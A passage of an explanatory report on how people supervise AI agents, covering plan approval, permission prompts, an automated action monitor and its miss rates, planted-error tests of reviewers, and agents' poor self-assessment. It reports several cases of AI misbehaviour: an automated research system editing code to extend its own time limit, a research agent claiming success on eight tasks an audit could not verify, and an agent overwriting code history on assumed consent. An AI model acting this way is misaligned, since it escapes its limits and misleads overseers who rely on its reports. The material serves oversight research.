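If this view is right, the manager shouldn't use the reasoning to explain why the agent chose a supplier, or to judge whether it will choose well next time. She can still use it as a list of claims to check. If the agent wrote "The fifth supplier's prices are probably similar", she can check that supplier's price list, whatever role the sentence played in the model's computation.

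She can also test an explanation herself. If the agent writes that it chose supplier C for its delivery record, she can remove the delivery records and run the comparison several times, since answers vary from run to run. If the agent keeps recommending C and gives a new reason, the delivery record probably wasn't decisive.

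## Approving plans and actions while the agent works

The agent may already have placed the order by the time the manager has tested its explanation for choosing supplier C. To stop a bad order, she has to step in earlier. She can do so when she writes the instructions, when the agent proposes a plan or asks permission for an action, or at any moment while it runs.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) distinguish "steering" an agent, which means configuring and guiding it before it runs, from monitoring it during the run and auditing it afterwards. They argue that people can intervene usefully only if they know what the agent can and can't do, see enough of what it is doing and have real control over it.

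### Supervising agents in a fly laboratory

Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test how well coding agents do ordinary research tasks. The cases come from a single team, so they aren't evidence of how often agents fail, but they do show how demanding supervision is, even for people who know the work well.

The team had to decide how much to tell the agent. A minimal prompt gave it the goal, the data and the form of the result. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made data-handling functions. With a minimal prompt, the agent has to work out the method itself and may get it wrong. A scientist writing a maximal prompt has to foresee what could go wrong and do much of the thinking herself. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that such a prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the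 test, so that the agent would get credit for the scientists' work.

A purchasing manager who only wants a good report has no reason to object to that, though she may mind how long it takes. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt and used more tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) with the maximal one. The detailed instructions therefore cost more to run, and they also take more work to write.

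A supervisor can also set limits instead of describing the method. Restricting the agent's folders, spending or outside services prevents particular failures whatever method it chooses, as long as the agent can't change the restriction. When experiments by Sakana AI's automated research system ran past a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit. A manager who doesn't want an agent to order anything should therefore withhold the password to the ordering system, not just tell the agent not to order.

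A supervisor monitoring an agent needs a sign of trouble that she can read quickly. Ryo, the project's lead researcher, showed one to Passi and Singh. The agent had to label whether a fly's leg was on the ground or swinging at each moment of a video. Ryo plots the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly's legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines don't alternate, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. Someone who knows how flies walk can do this check in seconds.

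It can miss an indexing error, though. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB, another programming language, numbers them from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the lines still alternate, but if a stride lasts 12 frames, with one lift and one landing, two of every 12 labels are wrong.

(Ryo's team didn't watch agents continuously. It ran them under fixed conditions and examined the results afterwards, so the plot is an example of a good warning sign and not evidence that people can use one during a run.)

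The same team also reconstructed how an agent had reached its answer and found an error that only an audit would have caught. Agents had to compare the flies' speed with a light on and with it off. The laboratory's method is to work out an average for each fly and then average those figures. One agent instead used a single fly to represent the whole group, and its answer passed the test because that fly happened to move at close to the average speed. If five flies speed up by 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 millimetres per second when the light comes on, the average is 5. An agent that picks the third fly will report the correct figure, but one that picks the first will report 1.

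### Agreeing on a plan

Reading a plan usually takes less time than reconstructing a run, and the agent hasn't yet done anything that needs undoing. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) examines how involvement in planning and in execution affects the results and whether people trust the agent the right amount. In the experiment, 248 people worked with an AI agent on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation.

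Taking part could improve results by letting people repair weak plans and fix mistakes in execution. But it didn't help them judge when to trust the agent. He et al. think that plausible plans may have misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong. Taking part also demanded a lot of mental effort and made people less confident in their decisions. In some tasks, people made good plans worse by editing them.

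A sensible plan, like the flowchart of the aquarium task, doesn't show how well the agent will carry out each step. Passi and Singh point out that agents also revise their plans as they run into errors. If the agent estimates a price it had planned to collect, the manager will have approved a step the agent didn't carry out.

Developers seem to direct coding agents mostly through the plan. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A model classified each decision as the user's or the agent's. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). Users who seemed expert in the task also handed over longer stretches of work, with each prompt leading to about 12 actions, compared with five for novices.

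These figures fit Mitchell and colleagues' claim that people assume an agent will follow its plan, but they don't establish it. A developer may decide what to build, let the agent choose which files to change, and still test the result carefully. To find out whether experienced developers treat a plan as a reliable stand-in for the work, researchers would have to test whether these developers notice when an agent departs from its plan.

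### Approving single actions

An approval prompt covers a specific action, such as deleting a folder, rather than a plan. Claude Code used to show one by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why the company lets software check most actions instead.

Users approved 97% of these prompts but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented. Anthropic suspects that many people approve prompts by reflex, though it accepts that most of the commands are probably safe. The approval rate alone can't show whether people review the prompts carefully, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of the commands if 97% were harmless.

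The 39% figure is just as ambiguous. A developer may reject a plan because it contains an error, because she would rather use a different database, or because reading it made her realise she had asked for the wrong thing. But few people have preferences about a command that lists the files in a folder. The gap between 3% and 39% suggests people use plans to direct the work, but it doesn't show that they are better at finding errors in plans.

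Anthropic has more direct evidence from an experiment. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. (Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.)

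Just 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published counts also reveal how far the two overlapped:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943 dangerous commands instead of 937, and the other 110 would still have gone through.

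Testers did worse in long sessions, which is consistent with research on vigilance. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been faster clickers to begin with.

The 13.6% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often developers at work would detect dangerous commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects and lost nothing if a command deleted something, whereas an engineer might well recognise a command that would erase her own database. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and real ones may be subtler. Anthropic was also justifying a change to its own product. Its article doesn't report how many safe commands the testers or the automated check stopped in this study,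 so we can't tell how much of the gap between them comes from better judgement and how much from a greater readiness to block commands.

Many people also avoid the approval prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had run Claude Code with its permission checks off or told it not to ask again about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that approve certain commands automatically, and many of these rules allowed any Python program to run, which can do almost anything. A company that requires approval for every action may therefore get much less supervision than it expects.

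### Letting software check actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the automated check. The agent may always read files, and it may edit files inside the project folder, where developers can review the changes later. A second model checks most other actions, including shell commands and web requests. It first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about any action it flagged.

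The second model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. The designers withheld these to keep the agent from persuading the second model to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. A manager follows the same principle by relying more on the action log than on the agent's stated reasoning.

When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide.

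In tests of an earlier version, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions. It missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had actually attempted. With so few dangerous actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the agent might overwrite the code's history. The user knows whether she meant that, so she has an advantage in the cases where the check is weakest, if she sees them and has the patience to read them.

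Software could help by checking each action and asking the user only about the ones it stops. As a rough example, suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the check stops 89% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of safe ones. (The two rates come from different tests.) Out of 10,000 actions, it would stop about 9 of the 10 dangerous ones and about 40 safe ones. The user would see about 49 prompts instead of 10,000, and nearly one in five would be for a dangerous action, so she would have good reason to read each one. But the check would still let about one dangerous action through without her seeing it.

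There is also weaker evidence from real use. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severely harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm. If people use manual approval for their riskiest work, it will look worse in such a comparison even if it protects them.

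Anthropic mainly compares the automated check with an average user clicking through prompts. Its engineers write that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. The company still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that run a live service.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on several of its plans, so people who never write code will use it too. The published data cover only Claude Code, and a check that detects a command to delete a database may not catch a bad order for steel.

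### Interrupting instead of approving

Many experienced users had stopped approving each action well before the default changed. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published that February, people with fewer than 50 sessions gave Claude Code full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from about 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and its next stop.)

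Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which users stop approving every step and instead watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but users who have switched off approval prompts can stop the agent only by interrupting it, so interruptions could rise even if they watch the agent no more closely than before. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

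The people with 750 sessions may have been different from the start. The data cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared five months later. To reach 750 sessions in that time, a person had to average about five a day.

In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% and stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Other interruptions came from users who already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If the 32% also applies to experienced users, they correct the agent or give it missing context in about 3% of turns.

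We can't tell from the usage data whether the agent needed correcting in 3% of turns or in 20%. The data don't include errors that users missed, so we can't calculate what share of errors they caught. The data also don't show whether a user who didn't interrupt a turn was following closely or doing something else.

The agent can also stop to ask for clarification. Anthropic found that Claude Code did this more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Stopping to ask is useful because nobody has to be watching when a question arises, but Anthropic warns that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

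### Watching a run

A supervisor has to be watching, and understand what she sees, to interrupt at the right moment. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who use AI agents daily. Ten said they often watched the agent work. This sometimes helped, as when one of them saw an agent "looking at the wrong folder" and stopped it. But participants mostly found the traces illegible, and watching often felt like a waste of time. When they turned to something else, they tended to spend longer on it than they intended.

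The amount of text agents produce makes it harder to supervise them as they work. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents asked to find which two US presidents' birthplaces in the United States are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words. Reading it at 240 words a minute takes about half an hour, and a supervisor watching live would have to keep up while the agents worked.

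Pu and colleagues built a side panel that points out decisions the agent made because the user's instructions left them open. It also suggests ideas to explore and lets the user ask questions about the work. Sixteen people made short videos or simple web tools with and without the panel. The typical wait for the agent was a little over a minute. Participants left the agent's browser tab in 7 of 63 waits with the panel, compared with 26 of 56 without it.

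Participants also noticed gaps in their instructions that they would otherwise have found only in the finished work. However, they reported more mental effort, especially when the panel's suggestions were too far ahead of the agent.

This is good evidence that the panel kept people on the page, but the researchers didn't measure whether it helped them catch more of the agent's errors. People also spent some of the extra time planning their next request, which is useful but isn't supervision.

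### Inspecting each step of a spreadsheet

Software can also make the agent pause until the user has reviewed its work. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) describe Pista, an Excel agent they built. Pista pauses when it changes data or calculations, or makes a decision that affects later steps, and it groups smaller operations together. At each pause, the user can see the formula, the cells it draws on and an explanation. If one formula fills 500 cells, reading it is much quicker than checking 500 results.

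The user can also question or correct a single step. In an early trial with eight people, several hesitated to make corrections because they couldn't predict what would change later in the spreadsheet. Pista therefore redoes the later steps on a separate branch and keeps the original, so users can compare the two.

Twelve graduate students and four people who worked in financial analytics then tried the finished system. Each did one task with Pista and another with a plain agent that made all its changes at once and summarised them afterwards. Both tasks had five requirements and involved writing formulas and cleaning data.

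| Average result | Pista | Plain agent |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements met | 53% | 50% |
| Issues detected per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Words per prompt | 12.9 | 27.6 |
| Relevant points when explaining what the agent did | 4.38 | 2.94 |

Participants understood more of what Pista had done and could correct it with much shorter prompts. Both differences were statistically significant. Twelve of the 16 also felt a stronger sense of ownership over the result. The spreadsheets themselves were hardly any better, and nearly half of the requirements went unmet even when people could inspect every step. (With only 16 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement.)

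The difference in detected issues is harder to interpret. The count includes some issues that the software found, and the researchers don't report how many issues there were in total, so the result doesn't give a detection rate.

Sabouri and colleagues argue that taking part in the work creates the conditions for calibrated trust, but their results don't show that it produced such trust. Participants said they trusted Pista more, although its results weren't clearly more accurate. One said that because of this trust, they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" when checking. The study by He and colleagues similarly found no clear evidence that people's trust became more accurate when they took part in the work.

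Pista's pauses still have an advantage over approval of a plan alone, because they let a user who knows spreadsheets check the formulas the agent has written, not just what it intends to do.

Pista's rule for when to pause could be useful elsewhere, though the researchers didn't compare it with other rules. The purchasing manager wouldn't need to approve every page the agent opens. She could have it stop between collecting the prices and ranking the suppliers, when she can still ask for the missing price list, and again before it places an order.

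## How much to check, and how review results should change trust

Each time the manager stops the agent to look at its work, she spends time that she bought the agent to save. A review is worth that time if it prevents, on average, a larger loss than it costs. Let p be the probability that a piece of work contains a serious error, d the detection rate, L the loss that she can still avoid if she finds the error, and C the cost of the review. She should review when

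p × d × L > C.

Suppose 5% of an AI agent's supplier reports contain an error that would cost the company $2,000. A quick read that catches 40% of errors is worth 0.05 × 0.40 × $2,000 = $40. A deeper review that also covers the sources and the action log, and catches 65%, is worth $65. The deeper review therefore pays if it costs less than $25 more than the quick one. (These figures are illustrative. The 40% is close to the share of silent defects that programmers resolved in Dissanayake's experiment, but no study supplies the 65%.)

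The rule leaves out the cost of correct work that a reviewer sends back. If the deeper review rejects another 5% of the correct reports and each rejection wastes $100, those rejections add $4.75 to the average cost per report, and the $25 falls to about $20.

The statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed a simpler rule for factories in 1986. Michel Baudin's blog (2017) explains that he divided the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of accepting a defective one. The factory should inspect every part if the share of defective parts is above that figure, and none if it is below. When inspectors miss some defects, the break-even share becomes C / (d × L), where C is the cost of one inspection, d is the share of defects that inspectors catch, and L is the loss from accepting a defect. If reviewing a report costs $30 and an error could cost $2,000, the review breaks even at an error rate of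 1.5% if it finds every error, and at 3.75% if it finds 40% of them.

Deming thought inspecting a sample of each delivery was a waste of money. That makes sense if the factory already knows the error rate and the rate stays steady. A manager with a new AI agent doesn't know its error rate, so she needs to review some of its work to estimate it.

### When the average misleads

L covers only the loss she can still avoid, so if the company can't recover a payment, reviewing it before the agent sends it is worth far more than reviewing it afterwards.

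One very large loss can also distort the average. Suppose that out of 100 errors, 99 cost $100 each and one, an order for the wrong steel that nobody can cancel, costs $190,100. The average is $2,000, so the rule seems to justify spending up to $40 on a quick read of every report. But for an ordinary report, the quick read is worth only $2. If orders that the company can't cancel also go wrong 5% of the time, the deeper review is worth about $6,200 per order, so the manager should calculate the value separately for these orders. If one bad order could bankrupt the company, she should spend even more than the rule suggests, because later savings couldn't make up for the loss.

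Errors with a shared cause create a similar problem. If each of 100 reports has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, about five will be wrong, and more than ten will be wrong only about 1% of the time. Suppose instead that all 100 use the same exchange-rate table, which has a 5% chance of being out of date. The average is still five wrong reports, but either none are wrong or all 100 are, which would cost $200,000. Checking the table once could replace 100 separate reviews.

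Reviewers can share blind spots too. Two reviewers who each catch 40% of errors will together catch 64% if their misses are independent, but only 40% if they miss the same ones. Ding and colleagues warn that AI reviewers from one model family tend to find the same false claims plausible, so their agreement may make people more confident without providing more evidence.

### What a clean record proves

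Suppose the manager checks 60 randomly chosen reports and finds no errors. If she never misses an error, each report passes with probability 1 − p, and all 60 pass with probability (1 − p)<sup>60</sup>. To get an upper limit with 95% confidence, she looks for the error rate at which a clean run of 60 would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)<sup>60</sup> = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/60</sup> ≈ 4.9%.

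Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of clean cases. Here it gives 3/60, or 5%. This is an upper limit, and the true rate could be much lower.

Most reviewers do miss errors, and vets have the same problem when they try to show that a herd is free of disease. Their tests miss some infected animals. The formula in *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection by combining transmission model predictions* therefore multiplies the share of infected animals by the test's sensitivity, which is the share of infected animals that it detects. If we substitute the reviewer's detection rate and assume no false alarms, the calculation becomes

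(1 − d × p)<sup>60</sup> = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / (60 × d).

With a detection rate of 40%, the limit rises to 12.5% (12.2% without the shortcut). The manager would need about 150 clean reports to bring it back to 5%.

A weak output review inflates trust in an agent because it misses errors. Suppose 10% of the agent's reports are wrong. A reviewer who catches every error would find none in 60 reports less than once in 500 tries, but a reviewer who catches 40% of errors would find none about 9% of the time. Over a longer run, the second reviewer would find about four errors per 100 reports and might conclude that the agent is 96% reliable. To correct for the errors she missed, she should divide the error rate she found by her detection rate, which gives 4% / 0.40 = 10%.

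If she gets busier and her detection rate falls to 20%, she will find only two errors per 100. The agent will seem to have improved, although its work is the same. She may then decide to check less, and find even fewer errors.

The correction works only for errors that she has some chance of finding. Suppose a quick read catches 80% of arithmetic mistakes and none of the prices that the agent guessed. If both kinds of error are equally common, her overall detection rate is 40%, but even 10,000 reports in which she found no errors would be no evidence about the guessed prices. She therefore has a reason to check the sources and the log for the reports in her sample, even if a quick read is enough for the rest.

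The calculation also assumes that the reports are independent. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* explains how to adjust for animals from the same herd, which tend to be alike, by using the design effect:

D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ,

where b is the number of animals sampled from each herd and ρ, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how alike they are. Suppose the 60 reports came from six batches of ten, each based on one price list, and ρ is 0.2. D is then 2.8, so the 60 reports count as only about 21 independent ones. Even with perfect detection, the limit rises from 5% to about 14%. In animal research, ρ is usually below 0.05 for diseases that don't spread, but reports that share a price list could be much more alike than that.

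### Testing the reviewer with planted errors

The manager needs to know d to make any of these corrections, and she can't get it from a list of approvals. Ding and colleagues point out that a record of accept-or-reject decisions is no evidence that the reviewer could tell good work from bad, because a careful approval looks the same in the record as one given without checking.

The ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, recommends logging when reviewers override an AI system and why. This log shows that reviewers sometimes disagree with the system, but not which errors they missed. The guidance also suggests "mystery shopping" exercises, which use deliberately misleading information to check that human review is meaningful.

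Airports routinely test baggage screeners by projecting stored images of guns, bombs and knives onto X-ray pictures of real bags and recording how many each screener finds. At many airports, screeners who score too low have to retrain and pass a test before they return to work. The images also give screeners regular feedback, which they would otherwise lack because real weapons are rare.

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average detection rate of 88% at one European airport. Fifty-one screeners then judged 600 of the images and considered 34% unrealistic, either because the weapon looked wrongly placed (for example, running through the heel of a shoe) or because no attacker would leave it there (for example, a gun on top of a small purse). They considered 65% unrealistic when the weapon was projected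 onto loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when it was projected inside a bag.

Unrealistic images should be easier to spot, so the 88% probably overstates how many real weapons the screeners would find. The scores are more useful for comparing screeners, since those who do better on the planted images also do better on a separate certification test. Offices also have difficulty making planted errors realistic. A planted price of $9,999 will test very little. A fairer test is to take an error that a customer found in an earlier report and put it into a new one.

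Reviewers may also find out that a test is under way. *Aviation Security* (Grover, 2016), testimony to the US Senate, describes tests in which role players carried prohibited items through airport checkpoints. Local staff of the Transportation Security Administration ran the tests at 40 airports, and the agency then hired a contractor to repeat them. Screeners at most of these airports did worse in the contractor's tests. Officials were still looking for the causes, but the first results seemed to confirm their suspicion that the local tests had not stayed secret. A company could reduce this risk by having someone outside the reviewing team plant the errors.

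Planting errors to measure how many a reviewer catches can also change how many she catches, because people miss rare things more often. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a laboratory version of baggage screening in which the share of targets people missed rose fourfold when the proportion of bags containing one fell from 50% to 1%. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people are less willing to report a target when targets are rare, and they look at fewer objects. If this applies to reports, a reviewer's detection rate may fall as the AI agent improves, and a reviewer who meets a planted error in every fifth report will probably catch a larger share of errors than she would in an ordinary month.

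It might seem that planting errors all the time would keep her alert, but the evidence is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier set of seven attempts to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked gave them bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it raised false alarms as well. In breast screening, inserted test cases detected no more cancers than having two people read each scan. TSA itself concluded in 2017, according to GAO's *Aviation Security*, that planted images were effective for keeping screeners vigilant but did not provide the information it needed to design training. (GAO is the US Government Accountability Office, where Grover was a director.)

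A test also needs more planted errors than most teams would like. If a reviewer finds 8 out of 20, her detection rate is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 64%. With 60 clean reports, the upper limit on the agent's error rate could therefore be from about 8% to 26%. Someone also has to list the planted errors and remove every one before the reports go out.

### Raising, lowering and resetting trust

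The manager can use the reviewer's detection rate to decide how far a result should change her trust. Suppose she considers two possibilities: the agent gets either 1% or 10% of its supplier reports wrong. She is 66.5% confident that the rate is 1%. She then reviews 30 reports. By Bayes' rule, her confidence should change as follows:

| Result of 30 reviews | Detection rate | Confidence that the error rate is 1% |
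|---|---|---|
| No errors | 100% | 97% |
| No errors | 40% | 86% |
| One error | 40% | 37% |

A clean result should raise her trust less if the review was weak. One error outweighs 29 clean reports here because a reviewer who misses most errors would seldom find any if the agent were really wrong only 1% of the time. (Real error rates aren't limited to two values, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern.)

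The manager should keep a separate record for each type of task so that her trust matches the task at hand. If the agent has formatted 900 tables without an error and got 10 out of 100 price searches wrong, its overall error rate of 1% overstates the risk in formatting and understates the risk in price searches. Separate records take longer to fill, which limits how finely she can divide the work. It makes sense to group tasks that could fail for the same reason. Comparing steel suppliers and comparing bolt suppliers probably belong together, but drafting a supplier contract belongs in a different record.

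A record also applies to a particular version of the agent. If the provider replaces the model after the first 40 of 60 clean reports, only the last 20 are direct evidence about the new model. At a 40% detection rate, the limit rises from about 12% to about 35%. A new tool, changed instructions or a new kind of input can have a similar effect, for example when price lists arrive as scanned images instead of spreadsheets. The detection rate d may also change when a new person takes over the reviewing.

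Throwing away the whole record after every small update would be wasteful. Vets have a way to keep part of it. One of the methods in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* starts from the probability that a population was free of disease and takes account of the chance that disease has since come in. By analogy, if the manager was 95% confident in the old version and thinks there is a 30% chance that the update raised the error rate to 10%, her confidence should fall to

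0.95 × (1 − 0.30) = 66.5%.

The table uses that as its starting point. The 30% is a judgement, and she might choose 5% for a change to the agent's menus or 50% for a new model. If she has no idea what figure to choose, she can treat the updated agent as a new one.

She should also decide in advance which results will lead to more checking, because errors are easy to explain away once the agent is part of the routine. The ICO's guidance recommends setting a target accuracy rate and a tolerance, and suggests returning to manual review when automated decisions fall below that level. In the purchasing department, the rule might be that after one serious error in a month, every report of that type gets a full review until 30 in a row are correct.

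### Choosing which work to review

If the manager can't review every report, she can pick some at random, pick the ones most likely to be wrong or cause harm, or pick the ones the AI agent flags as uncertain.

Suppose the agent writes 1,000 reports, of which 50 are wrong. Those 50 include 20 of the 100 reports on new suppliers and 30 of the 900 on familiar suppliers. Suppose also that the reviewer detects 40% of the wrong reports she checks. If she reviews 100 reports at random, about five will be wrong and she will find about two of them. If she reviews the 100 reports on new suppliers instead, she will find eight.

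Choosing by risk therefore prevents more loss, but the 100 reports on new suppliers don't show how often the agent is wrong about familiar ones. They also cover only risks she has already thought of. If an update makes the agent misread invoices from a supplier it has handled well for years, she may find out only from a random check.

Letting the agent choose what gets checked would be convenient and would need no list of risks. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested how well agents predict success on 100 difficult programming tasks. For each of three models, all since replaced by newer ones, one agent wrote the code and another agent built on the same model estimated the probability that it was correct. The assessing agent could read files but couldn't run the tests.

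The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the estimates separated good work from bad. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success receives a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Actual success | Predicted success after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work | AUROC after looking for bugs |
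|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

For choosing what to review, the low AUROC scores are a more serious problem than the overconfidence. If an agent always overstated its chances of success by 40 points, the manager could still review the reports with the lowest estimates. But a low AUROC means that the estimates rank the reports poorly. As a rough illustration, suppose the estimates follow a normal curve and the manager reviews the lowest fifth. That fifth would contain about 28% of the failures with an AUROC of 0.58 and about 36% with 0.64, compared with 20% if she chose at random.

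Seeing the finished code didn't help the assessing agents. All three models scored slightly higher before the work began than in an ordinary review afterwards, although with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution draws attention away from how hard the task was. In one example, the agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because it might not find the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing a neat but faulty solution, it gave 82%. Estimates made during the work were hardly more useful, because agents usually became less confident by about the same amount whether they were succeeding or failing.

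When asked whether the code was correct, the assessing agent gave 72% of failures at least a 70% chance of being correct. Telling it to look for bugs instead reduced that share to 45% but roughly doubled the cost, from $0.23 to $0.52 per task. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered estimates for good and bad work about equally, so it didn't help a manager tell them apart. For the other two models, estimates fell further for bad work, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

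Better signals may come from outside the agent's own estimate. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), from Salesforce AI Research, calculates confidence from features of the agent's whole run and reports better results than other methods on eight benchmarks. This is promising, but a method can outperform others and still be too unreliable to use for deciding which reports to leave unread.

A good overall score can also be misleading. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that scores pooled across tasks mix real foresight with differences in difficulty. Suppose an agent gives every formatting job a 95% chance of success and every price search 60%. Its estimates will seem informative because price searches fail more often, but the manager could have learned that from her own records, and the estimates won't help her choose between two price searches.

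On this evidence, an agent's doubts are a reason to review a report, but its confidence isn't a reason to skip the review. Ding and colleagues describe a research agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks. An audit could verify none of those successes, and a manager who reviewed only the work the agent was unsure about would have missed them all. A specific flag, such as "no price list found for the fifth supplier", is more useful than a confidence percentage because the manager can check it.

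Suppose the agent writes 100 reports a week and the manager has time to review 20. She might first review the six that lead to orders nobody can cancel, before the orders go out. She could then review seven that involve new suppliers or large sums, three in which the agent or the software flagged a missing source, and four chosen at random from the rest. At four a week, 60 random reviews would take 15 weeks. If the provider updates the model every ten weeks, she will never complete 60 for the same version. For the first month or so after an update, she would do better to choose the other 14 reports at random and open the sources for each one, before she goes back to concentrating on the riskier reports.

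## Review duties in law, auditing and software development

A purchasing manager can choose which 20 reports to open each week. Lawyers and auditors have less choice, because professional rules set out what a supervisor must check and who is responsible for mistakes. Software developers have no comparable regulator, but many teams follow an established routine for reviewing one another's work. These rules and routines predate AI agents.

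### Lawyers and the papers they file

The American Bar Association publishes model rules of conduct, which US states adapt into binding ones. Its Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, explains how the model rules apply to generative AI. Rule 5.1 covers the supervision of other lawyers, and Rule 5.3 covers help from nonlawyers, including outside services. Under the opinion, a firm's managers should set clear policies on AI use, and supervisors should make reasonable efforts to ensure that staff meet their professional duties when they use it. A supervisor is responsible for a subordinate's breach if she ordered or approved it, or knew about it in time to limit the harm and did nothing.

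How much a lawyer has to check depends on the tool and the task. In one of the opinion's examples, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts needn't read every contract if she has already compared the AI system's summaries with a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate. The opinion doesn't specify how large this sample must be. Even if all the summaries in a sample of 60 were correct, the true error rate could still be about 5%.

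Lawyers can rely less on sampling when they write to a court, because Rule 3.3 forbids them from knowingly making false statements to it. In September 2025, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 in *Noland v. Land of the Free* because 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. He had drafted the brief, used ChatGPT to improve it and checked the result for errors with other AI systems, but he hadn't reread it before filing.

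Checking the output would have been enough here. Looking up 23 quotations at three minutes each takes a little over an hour and requires no knowledge of how ChatGPT produced them. But even a quick check can be skipped if each side assumes that someone else has done it. The court held that the lawyer responsible for a filing must personally read and verify every citation in it. It also declined to award the lawyer's opponents their legal fees, partly because they hadn't alerted it to the false quotations.

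Checking the quotations wouldn't show what the brief left out. Rule 3.3 also requires lawyers to disclose any binding decision they know of that directly contradicts their case, if the other side hasn't mentioned it. If an AI agent searched only for favourable decisions, every citation could be genuine and the lawyer would still not know about an unfavourable one. She can find it by searching herself, or see from the agent's log that it never searched for unfavourable decisions. The model rules impose no general duty to keep such a log, though some judges require lawyers to disclose their use of AI or certify that they have checked its work.

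### Auditors and the evidence behind an opinion

Readers can't check an audit report by looking up a quotation. The auditor's opinion on a company's accounts is a few paragraphs long, and years may pass before anyone discovers that it was wrong. But auditors know the steps that lead to a sound opinion, so auditing is the kind of work for which Ouchi recommended behaviour control.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates audits of US-listed companies. Its supervision standard, *AS 1201*, requires the supervisor to evaluate whether the team performed and documented the work, whether the procedures achieved their objectives, and whether the results support the conclusions. The second test would be useful for AI agents too. An agent asked to compare current prices may open all five suppliers' price lists, as planned, and not notice that one is from last year. The step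 would then appear in the log even though it hadn't achieved its objective.

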